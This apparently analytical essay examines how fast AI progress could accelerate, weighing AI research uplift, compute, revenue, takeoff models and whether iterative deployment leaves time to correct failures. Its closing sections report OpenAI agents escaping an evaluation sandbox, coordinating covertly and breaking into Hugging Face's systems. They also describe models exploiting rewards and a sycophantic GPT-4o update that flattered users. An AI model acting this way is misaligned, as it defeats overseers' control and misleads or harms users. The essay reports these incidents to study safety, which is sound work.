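Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of overall progress. Suppose better algorithms normally supply half of progress and larger training runs the other half. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

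Finding those algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and research compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it would initially require four to nine times as much. The requirement then rises because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and Cotra guesses it will be around ten times in late 2026. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve times.

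People are poor judges of their own productivity, so experiments are valuable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI, and one coding task may not represent research as a whole.

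### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts METR's estimate of the acceleration but disputes the share that METR credits to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has more ideas to test, so it has a reason to give them more chips as well. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

P = L^0.55 × R^0.45

Here P is the pace of software progress, L is research labour from people and AI, and R is research compute. The benefit of a little more compute is the derivative of P with respect to R:

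0.45 × (L/R)^0.55

This depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies effective labour by K, the ratio rises and extra compute becomes more valuable. With a constant cost per chip, the company should keep adding compute until R has also grown by K, which restores the old ratio. Progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI labour and 36% to compute. The other 20% is unexplained.

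The change also affects how productive researchers must be. In the model, tripling software progress without extra compute takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If compute grows in proportion to labour, three times as much is enough. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported would then make software progress twelve times as fast, far above anything METR found. Either staff greatly overestimate the uplift, or something else, plausibly a shortage of chips, is holding research back.

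The staff METR interviewed give compute a prominent role. Tadepalli quotes one who felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following year, but Tadepalli suggests this is because Anthropic can buy more compute.

### What an extra research chip costs

The weakest assumption in the argument is that each additional unit of compute costs the same. Tadepalli admits that it is probably false. To see how much it matters, suppose that doubling research compute multiplies the cost of the next unit by c, and let γ = log₂ c. Repeating the calculation gives AI this share of the joint speedup from labour and compute:

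(0.55 + γ)/(1 + γ)

| Rise in cost per doubling of research compute | Growth in research compute if AI quadruples labour | AI's share of the joint speedup | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 1.6-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 140% | 1.5-fold | 80% | 64% |

The last column assumes, as Tadepalli does, that labour and compute together explain 80% of the acceleration. Under that assumption, a cost increase of just 15% per doubling reverses his conclusion that AI's share is below half. The broader claim that compute accounts for a substantial share holds even if costs rise much more steeply.

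Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, close to the 2.4-fold in the table. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives two further defences. The first is that if labour and compute can't easily replace each other, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with each doubling. The second is that although a larger weight on labour would support METR's figure, developers seem to spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight below 0.55.

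During a shortage, some of the chips used for research would otherwise serve customers. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that Anthropic built software to move computing capacity between model development, internal use and serving customers. The company can therefore easily give researchers more chips, but it may lose sales as a result.

Research already takes most of Anthropic's compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion. Revenue was about $16.3 billion, so each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than five dollars on average. Moving a chip from paying customers to research could therefore cost Anthropic several times the chip's rent in lost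 revenue, while using an idle chip for research costs only the rent.

In September, Anthropic also disclosed how it divided its research compute in one week of July. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report such figures regularly. About 12% of research compute went to AI-driven research and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap, and the percentages exclude compute used to serve customers. They also don't measure how much AI contributed, since AI may have written the code for experiments that people directed. Still, AI-driven research needs chips too, so even progress credited to AI labour depends partly on someone paying for compute.

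### Did research compute grow faster than usual?

Tadepalli's argument explains why Anthropic would want to add research compute, but not whether it added enough to speed up progress. Research compute was already growing quickly before the acceleration, and that growth helped maintain the old pace as discoveries got harder. Research compute can explain the faster pace only if it grew faster than before.

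Public figures allow a rough check. Company projections collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's training costs at $4.1 billion in 2025. If the part of the bill for the first half of 2026 that didn't go to serving customers all went to research, research spending was about $5.9 billion, or $12 billion a year. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, which implies growth of about fourfold a year. That matches the trend in total compute spending that You found since 2023.

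By this estimate, research compute grew at its usual rate until June, so it contributed little to the acceleration before then. In the third quarter, total compute spending rose by almost 80%. If research kept the same share, its compute budget was about a third above the old trend, which would make software progress about 14% faster in Tadepalli's model. Part of the increase paid for expensive short-term capacity, so computing power grew by less than spending.

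I think this is weak evidence for METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration. The 2025 figure is a projection, the accounting categories may not match, and Anthropic may have moved chips from training to experiments without changing the total. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading laboratory were slow to adjust its use of compute. But a laboratory can move chips between teams much faster than it can acquire more, and Anthropic was short of capacity for much of 2026.

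The disagreement is also partly about how to divide credit between AI and compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of extra compute because the compute became useful only once AI could help. That is reasonable for explaining what set off the acceleration, but misleading for predicting what would happen without customers, because revenue pays for the chips.

Revenue can matter a great deal even if it caused none of the acceleration. Suppose research compute would normally quadruple over the next year, but a lack of funding keeps it flat. In Tadepalli's model, software progress at the end of the year is 46% slower than it would have been, since 4^(−0.45) is about 0.54.

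### What this means for the revenue loop

The condition for combined loops to accelerate was rα/d + ns + mnα/d > 1. If we measure capability as effective compute and leave data aside, α and s are both 1, because doubling either algorithmic efficiency or training compute doubles the result. The condition becomes

r/d + n + mn/d > 1

The remaining elasticities are much less certain:

| Elasticity | What it measures | State of the evidence |
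|---|---|---|
| m | Response of algorithmic progress to research compute | Greenblatt's model uses 0.45, but nobody has measured it directly |
| d | How much harder progress becomes | Roughly known relative to research inputs, from past growth rates |
| r | Response of algorithmic progress to better AI | Rough estimates from staff reports, METR's assessment and small experiments |
| n | Response of compute purchases to capability | Compute has grown 0.6–0.9% for each 1% of revenue growth, but the effect of capability on revenue is unknown |

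It is tempting to fill the gaps by dividing one growth rate by another. Suppose effective compute grows steadily at rate G, and we credit all growth in compute purchases and research labour to better AI. Training compute then grows at nG, and algorithmic efficiency at (r + mn)G/d. The two must add up to G, so

n + (r + mn)/d = 1

The loop's calculated total is always exactly 1, its threshold, whatever is causing the growth. This is another form of Sahal's identity. If investors would have funded part of the growth anyway, or developers would have hired more people anyway, the true total is below 1.

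To do better, researchers need cases in which revenue and compute move separately. Early 2026 was nearly such a case. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its compute because it couldn't get chips quickly enough, yet METR found that its models were improving at about twice the old rate. The unexpected revenue could have paid for staff and data, but most of the chips Anthropic would eventually buy with it had not yet arrived.

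## What the revenue loop implies for the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. If revenue sets the pace, takeoff should last years. Before each improvement, customers must find uses for the latest model, lenders must decide whether the sales will last, and builders need a year or two to turn the money into working chips. Outsiders would also see takeoff coming from company accounts and capital spending.

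If AI systems can do AI research themselves, developers can make progress on the chips they already have, even without new sales. Capability could therefore grow much faster than revenue.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At its recent growth rate of 3% a year, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

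Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as large an effect. People would therefore use weaker systems first, and these would transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. The revenue loop fits this argument, since sales of the weaker systems would help pay for the stronger ones.

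Critics argued that an AI slightly below human level might be nearly useless, since chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but never built cities. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage.

The success of chatbots and coding agents supports Christiano on that point. But developers can also use a weaker AI for AI research, where it may matter a great deal without adding much to world output. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano assessed the situation in November and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. World output might still double in four years before it doubled in one, because robots and factories take time to build, but the four-year doubling would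 then come too late to serve as a warning.

### How much of takeoff depends on buying compute?

Tom Davidson's compute-centred model measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, and AI that could do all of them. His median guess was that crossing this gap takes about 3,000 times more effective compute (3.5 orders of magnitude). He expected effective compute to grow about 20-fold a year over that period, with spending doubling, chips improving 1.6-fold and algorithms improving sixfold each year. At that rate, the crossing takes about three years. Spending supplies roughly a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

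We can redo the calculation with growth rates from 2026. The table shows how many years the same gap would take to cross:

| | Training compute grows fivefold a year | Grows 2.6-fold | Stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency triples each year | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| AI has doubled the overall pace through better algorithms | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The middle column uses the recent growth of the world's total compute, which will eventually limit the leading developers. The bottom row covers the case where the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic applies generally and comes entirely from better algorithms.

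A developer that can't buy more compute loses more than four years in the top row but less than eight months in the bottom row. Revenue from customers therefore matters much less to the speed of takeoff if AI is already doing a lot of the research. The bottom right figure is too optimistic, though, because a developer with a flat budget would also have fewer new chips for experiments, so its algorithms would improve more slowly.

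The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model. Davidson's aggressive case was a tenfold gap that takes six months to cross, and his conservative case was a gap of eight orders of magnitude that takes 16 years. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at 25%, shorter than three years at 50% and shorter than ten years at 80%, assuming that AI able to do all these tasks arrives by 2100.

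### A software explosion on existing chips

Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's 2025 report on automated research, asked what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed from the day AI could do all AI research. Developers could immediately run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The research-automation loop would then accelerate only if software improved by more than one doubling for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months, based on doubling times of eight months for training and roughly four months for running a model, though the second figure also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Research effort had probably grown more slowly than efficiency, so they concluded that the loop would probably accelerate. If it did, AI could become dramatically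 more capable within months.

Eth and Davidson's argument has to account for two physical delays. Experiments need chips, and a large training run can take months. They answer that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both. Suppose a run takes four months, and each generation of AI halves the training time for the next. The runs then take 4 + 2 + 1 + … months, which never adds up to more than eight. But each halving uses a doubling in efficiency that could have gone into a better model, so each generation improves less when runs are shortened.

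Ramez Naam, who predicted the boom in solar power, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, that puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the upper estimate of about 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam wrote before METR published its assessment, which should raise these estimates somewhat. But a twofold speedup doesn't show that the threshold is near, because a self-accelerating loop has to keep raising the pace.

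Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

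### How sales prepare the way for automated research

A takeoff that starts with revenue can later continue without it, because a developer can use the chips its customers paid for to run automated researchers.

Automation also makes each chip more valuable for research. In the model Tadepalli used, doubling research compute while people do the work multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.45, a 37% increase. Once AI does all the work, doubling the chips doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so the pace doubles. This assumes the additional researchers can work in parallel, which won't always be true.

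Suppose two developers each quadruple their compute every year until they automate research, and one does so two years after the other. The later developer starts automated research with 16 times as much compute as the earlier one did, so in this model its software initially improves 16 times as fast, before accounting for how much harder further discoveries have become. Strong sales before automation could therefore make a later software explosion much faster, even if no customer buys anything after it begins.

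OpenAI and Anthropic are building up a stock of chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for these two companies. If revenue stalled, they would struggle to pay for new chips, but the existing ones could keep running as long as someone paid for rent and electricity.

### When developers use their best models internally

AI developers are already using AI much more in their own work. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude "led" over 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

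Internal use leaves fewer chips for paying customers in the short run, but it could make up for this by producing a better model to sell. According to a post reproduced in Naam's article, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said OpenAI ranks AI's ability to do AI research above making models that sell.

Even so, a developer would gain little by giving up its customers. Serving them took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Moving a full third to research would increase research compute by half and speed up software progress by a factor of 1.5^0.45, or about 20%, but the company would lose all its revenue. That makes sense only if the developer expects the research to yield returns before the money runs out, or if automated researchers make extra chips much more productive.

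A developer can avoid most of the cost by keeping only its newest model in-house and continuing to sell the previous one. It would lose some customers to rivals selling better models, but it might still earn enough to pay for its chips. Outsiders would then see steady revenue and modest product releases while research inside the company sped up.

### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations. An agent that books travel will meet problems its makers didn't foresee, and it will have to learn from mistakes that customers don't want to pay for. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he gives this as a reason why AI tools for writing research reports are more useful than shopping agents, which can waste someone's money.

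Cotra's main objection is that AI might learn general skills from games, code and work inside AI companies, then apply them elsewhere with little practice. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He also said his views would change substantially if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. Anthropic's 26% figure suggests some movement in that direction, but it covers only research and development.

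Patel argues that AI research needs less contact with customers than most work because its results are easy to measure, for instance by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In his replies to critics, he describes a study that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that most of the data improvements came from filtering and synthetic text, which don't require experts from outside machine learning. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that AI can't game.

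Narayanan's speed limit may hold for travel agents without holding for AI research. A failed experiment wastes chip time, which a developer can tolerate far more easily than an airline can tolerate wrong bookings. The limit would then slow adoption and revenue more than research, widening the gap between AI's capabilities and its revenue.

### Growth through the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most growth to come from automating work across the economy rather than from automating research alone. In an Epoch AI podcast, when both worked there, Erdil thought transformative AI was more than 30 years away, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu repeated the longer forecast in an April 2025 interview with Patel.

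*AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) argues that one very good input can't do much by itself. The Industrial Revolution involved changes in transport, finance, energy and many other fields that made one another more valuable. AI progress likewise needs chips, data and complementary inventions in other industries, according to the interview's summary. If this is right, the revenue loop is central to takeoff, because paying customers in many industries would finance those changes and supply the experience.

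Timing is the obvious difficulty, because AI doesn't have to automate every industry at once and developers are automating their own research early. If that works, the resulting systems could help produce the missing inventions.

By November 2026, Erdil had moved towards shorter timelines but remained sceptical of a software explosion. The table compares his forecasts with three others from that month. The figures for Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, come from Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*:

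| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029 |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |

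Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, which he described as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speedup. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, so research would have to accelerate about another threefold to reach Patel's scenario and another tenfold to reach the one Erdil doubts.

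### Robots that build robots

AI that had automated its own research would still need factories to transform the physical world. Davidson and his Forethought colleagues call rapid growth in robots and factories an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for physical production eventually doubling every week.

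Robots get round the biggest obstacle to the production loop, which is demand, because a robot economy that puts all its output into making more robots doesn't need customers. If X is cumulative robot production and the cost of a robot falls as X^(−b), then

growth rate of X = kX^b

This rises with X for any learning rate above zero. If production starts by doubling once a year, and each doubling cuts the cost and the time for the next doubling by the same percentage, we get:

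| Learning rate | Doublings until production doubles weekly | Years to get there | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 9.8 | About 190 billion-fold |
| 20% | 18 | 4.9 | About 200,000-fold |
| 26%, as for solar panels | 13 | 3.8 | About 9,000-fold |

In theory, even a modest learning rate produces weekly doublings within a decade, but the last column shows that the number of robots required depends heavily on the rate. At a 10% learning rate, an economy that began with a million robots would have to make about 190 million billion more to reach weekly doublings, and it would run short of materials or energy long before that. At 26%, it would have to make about nine billion.

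The calculation also applies one learning rate to everything robots need, including the steel, mines and power stations that a robot factory depends on. People have been making steel for so long that doubling all the steel ever made is much harder than doubling all the robots ever made, which is fairly easy at first. As with electrolysers, the parts that improve slowly would come to make up most of the cost.

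Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work. He doesn't use experience curves, relying instead on American government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. Output could double roughly every year with no new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

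The main change in Binder's model is that the supply of workers no longer limits how many machines the economy can use. A $30,000 robot that replaced someone paid $30 an hour and ran around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy would start with very few robots, so electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The model's main weakness is its premise that AI can replace every worker at low cost. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

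Forethought's use of experience curves led to a dispute about how superintelligent AI would affect them. One side argued that the curve would be steeper because AI would learn more from each robot. The other agreed that AI would learn more, perhaps as much from one robot as people learn from ten, but said this would only shift the curve. At a learning rate of 20%, the shift would be a one-time cut in costs of about half for a tenfold advantage and about 95% for a 10,000-fold advantage.

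A steeper curve has much larger consequences than a shift in the curve. Suppose people have a learning rate of 20% and AI has one of 30%. After AI's output has doubled ten times, people would have to make 64 times as much as AI to match its cost. After 20 doublings, they would have to make about 4,000 times as much. Those who favoured a shift found it hard to see why AI's advantage should keep growing.

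The reply was that people may reach a plateau. Builders who don't know physics might need a thousand failed attempts to get a rope bridge right, whereas a modern engineer can calculate the design and succeed the first time. Similarly, some problems might be beyond people however many robots they build. Both sides could accept that the human curve might flatten while AI's kept falling, even if AI's curve was no steeper before then. The difference between a one-time gain and a steeper curve matters most late in the process. Early on, the two could look much the same, and neither would remove the need to build mines and power stations.

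Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Factories build more machines as well as better ones, so the industrial loop doesn't depend on endless discoveries made with the same chips. The industrial loop is also slower to start, so a software explosion followed by an industrial one is more likely than the reverse.

### Observations that would tell the paths apart

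Most evidence so far fits both paths, because revenue and automated research grew together in 2026. They predict different things when one changes without the other:

| Observation | If revenue sets the pace | If automated research sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue stalls for several years | Capability growth slows as chip purchases fall | Capability growth continues |
| A developer's chip stock stays flat | Progress slows | Progress continues or speeds up |
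| The best models | Go on sale quickly, because sales pay for the next ones | Often stay inside the company |
| A developer with many chips but few customers | Falls behind when its funding runs out | Keeps up or takes the lead |
| Economic statistics | Investment and output rise before the most capable AI arrives | The most capable AI may arrive first |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in late 2026 while its research appeared to stay fast, and Patel asked Christiano about this contrast. It isn't yet a good test of whether revenue drives progress, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing and chips it had ordered earlier were still arriving. Even if all capability growth depended on revenue, it could therefore continue for a year or two after sales stopped.

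Withheld models are also ambiguous evidence, because a company might keep a model back if it is dangerous or too expensive to serve. The evidence would be stronger if developers repeatedly kept their best models for research even though they had enough spare chips to sell access.

US economic data showed little sign of takeoff as of June 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, of which seven were neutral, three gave mild evidence of explosive growth and two gave strong evidence. The last two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing long upward trends. Growth in output and productivity looked normal. This is evidence that a broad takeoff had not begun, but a software explosion inside a few companies could start without changing any of the 12 indicators.

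## Whether deployment leaves time to learn safety by trial and correction

The speed of takeoff also determines how many chances developers get to correct their mistakes. If each new system is a little more capable than the last, people can use it, see what goes wrong and fix the problem before anyone builds a more dangerous one. If capability grows a lot between corrections, developers have to rely on lessons from much weaker systems, and the new ones may fail differently.

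### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system gradually, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to make the next one safer. In early 2023, OpenAI argued that using weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which developers have "one shot to get it right". It also argued that a gradual transition would let governments and the public adapt "while the stakes are relatively low".

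OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) also gave the practical reason that nobody can predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model. By OpenAI's account, after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, explains when learning safety by trial and correction makes sense. If powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump, developers learn little from experience with weak systems and can at best practise by treating them as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the next, so developers can learn how to make the next one safe by studying how people use the current one. OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second.

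The 2025 document also acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future models may be too risky for general release. OpenAI might test those models in secure settings or give access only to trusted users. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still thought the document put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Brundage read it as nudging the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025), but early evidence of a new kind of failure is rarely that clear.

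### How the need for revenue affects testing

A developer that needs sales to pay for its next chips has to release models along the way, instead of keeping them all private until it has built something far more powerful. Outsiders can then study the released models. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed that this would be good for safety. Cotra hoped that AI would need billions of examples from real jobs, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Narayanan compared the defences that people build against weak models to an immune system.

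Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether AI companies would keep releasing their models at every stage. Cotra worried that the companies would put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested, while focusing most of their development on automating research. Narayanan thought the companies had already had to work harder on products than they wanted to.

The need for revenue also gives developers a reason to cut testing short. At Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, a model that raised sales by 10% would bring in about $675 million a month, so each extra month of testing would cost that much in sales. A slow developer could also lose its lead. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a developer that spent six months on this work while its rivals spent one might launch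 a model no better than one customers could already download for free.

In 2023, OpenAI called for effective governance of AI worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Evidence that competition has shortened particular tests is harder to find. Anthropic did loosen a pledge to stop building models if it couldn't keep them safe, and a report excerpted by the AI Now Institute gives competition as the reason. But that change doesn't show how long Anthropic tests its models.

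Customers can push the other way, since a business won't pay for an agent that deletes its files. But they can punish only the failures they notice, and they may like some behavior that they don't recognize as a failure.

### Twelve corrections or four

Suppose developers need three months to find a failure, fix it and release the improved model. They can make twelve such corrections if AI takes 36 months to reach a much higher capability level, but only four if it takes 12 months.

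The effect of corrections compounds. If each one removes 30% of the remaining serious failures, twelve corrections leave 1.4% of the original failures and four leave 24%. To reach 1.4% with four, developers would have to remove 66% each time. These figures are optimistic because more capable models also bring new failures.

A faster takeoff also makes each lesson less relevant to the next AI system. In Davidson's compute-centred model, takeoff requires about 3,000 times more effective compute. If developers have time to make twelve corrections during takeoff, effective compute roughly doubles between corrections, but it rises more than sevenfold if a faster takeoff leaves time for only four.

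Wider use gives developers more evidence in each round of trial and correction without increasing the number of rounds they can complete. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a trial with a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, while a release with 100 million will probably include about ten cases. Engineers must still work out the cause, retrain the model and check that the fix hasn't broken something else, and that work doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of users.

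### If AI also speeds up safety work

If AI made every step of the cycle three times as fast, a 12-month takeoff would again allow twelve corrections. AI can speed up analysis and programming more easily than it can speed up waiting, though. Some failures appear only after weeks of ordinary use. If each cycle includes w months of waiting and r months of work, and AI makes the work k times as fast, the number of corrections in T months is

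T/(w + r/k)

Here are the results for a 12-month takeoff and work that goes ten times as fast:

| Waiting in each cycle | Work in each cycle | Corrections without AI's help | Corrections with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 2.5 months | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 4 | 10 |
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 | About 6 |

With two months of waiting, even instant work would allow only six corrections.

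OpenAI is counting on this kind of help. In a description of its goals, the company said it would need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend. In its 2025 safety document, it called the idea of using AI's intelligence to align superintelligence "not yet proven".

In 2026, outside investigators examining how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had so many logs to read that they relied on other AI models to analyse them. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). If people have to check everything AI tells them about a failure, that checking will limit how quickly they can learn from it.

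Developers also choose how much to use AI for safety, and safety work took only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week it reported on. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety work, developers will make fewer corrections for each step in capability, even if they make more per year.

### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is the usual example of an industry that learned safety from experience. Figures from Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, show how much the risk to passengers has fallen worldwide. MIT News gives the figures up to 2017 and MIT News the last one:

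| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell 39-fold as flights accumulated. Barnett, quoted by MIT News, calls this "an aerial version of Moore's Law", but as with solar panels, the record alone can't separate the effect of experience from that of time. The argument that learning from experience made flying safer therefore depends on what happens after a crash.

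A plane crash is hard to hide. Investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer look for the cause and publish their findings so that the whole industry can act on them. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the airlines' trade association, IATA, is concerned that late investigations are holding back safety improvements.

Each aviation accident also does limited harm. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people, but none threatened the industry's ability to learn from it. By contrast, one faulty update to a popular chatbot can reach every user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

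Aviation also had decades to become safer. The risk of death from flying has halved about every ten years, a fall of only about 7% a year. In a 12-month takeoff, AI developers would have to learn much faster than that. They should be able to, because they can replace a faulty model within days, whereas airlines keep aircraft for decades.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

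OpenAI's experience with sycophancy in ChatGPT is the argument for iterative deployment at its strongest. The company had no test for sycophancy before launch, and wide release exposed the problem within three days. OpenAI then began adding such tests to its review process. It also learned how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no laboratory test would have revealed.

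But some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the full release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Part of the cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User feedback later helped to expose the fault, but it had probably helped to cause it and had also helped it pass review. Developers that learn from use therefore also need to recognise when user approval is misleading.

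Restoring the old model ended the problem for later conversations. It couldn't undo anything that people had already done on the model's advice.

### A break-in that began in a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a very difficult cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI and had little to do with customers. OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to work in, shared information through an improvised message board, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

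A developer that waits for customers to reveal problems would have missed this one. OpenAI had learned much from earlier deployments but applied those lessons mainly where customers would benefit, and it ran the evaluation without the safeguards it uses for its products. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

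Training had probably made the behaviour worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models had earned rewards in training after getting round restrictions. Cursor's Composer had similarly learned to exploit its reward, with much smaller consequences.

The dates give a rough idea of how long a serious correction takes. The first message on the improvised board appeared on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and published its findings on 26 August, 106 days after the first message. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at that point. So the three-month cycle in the earlier example is not especially pessimistic,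 at least for complicated failures.

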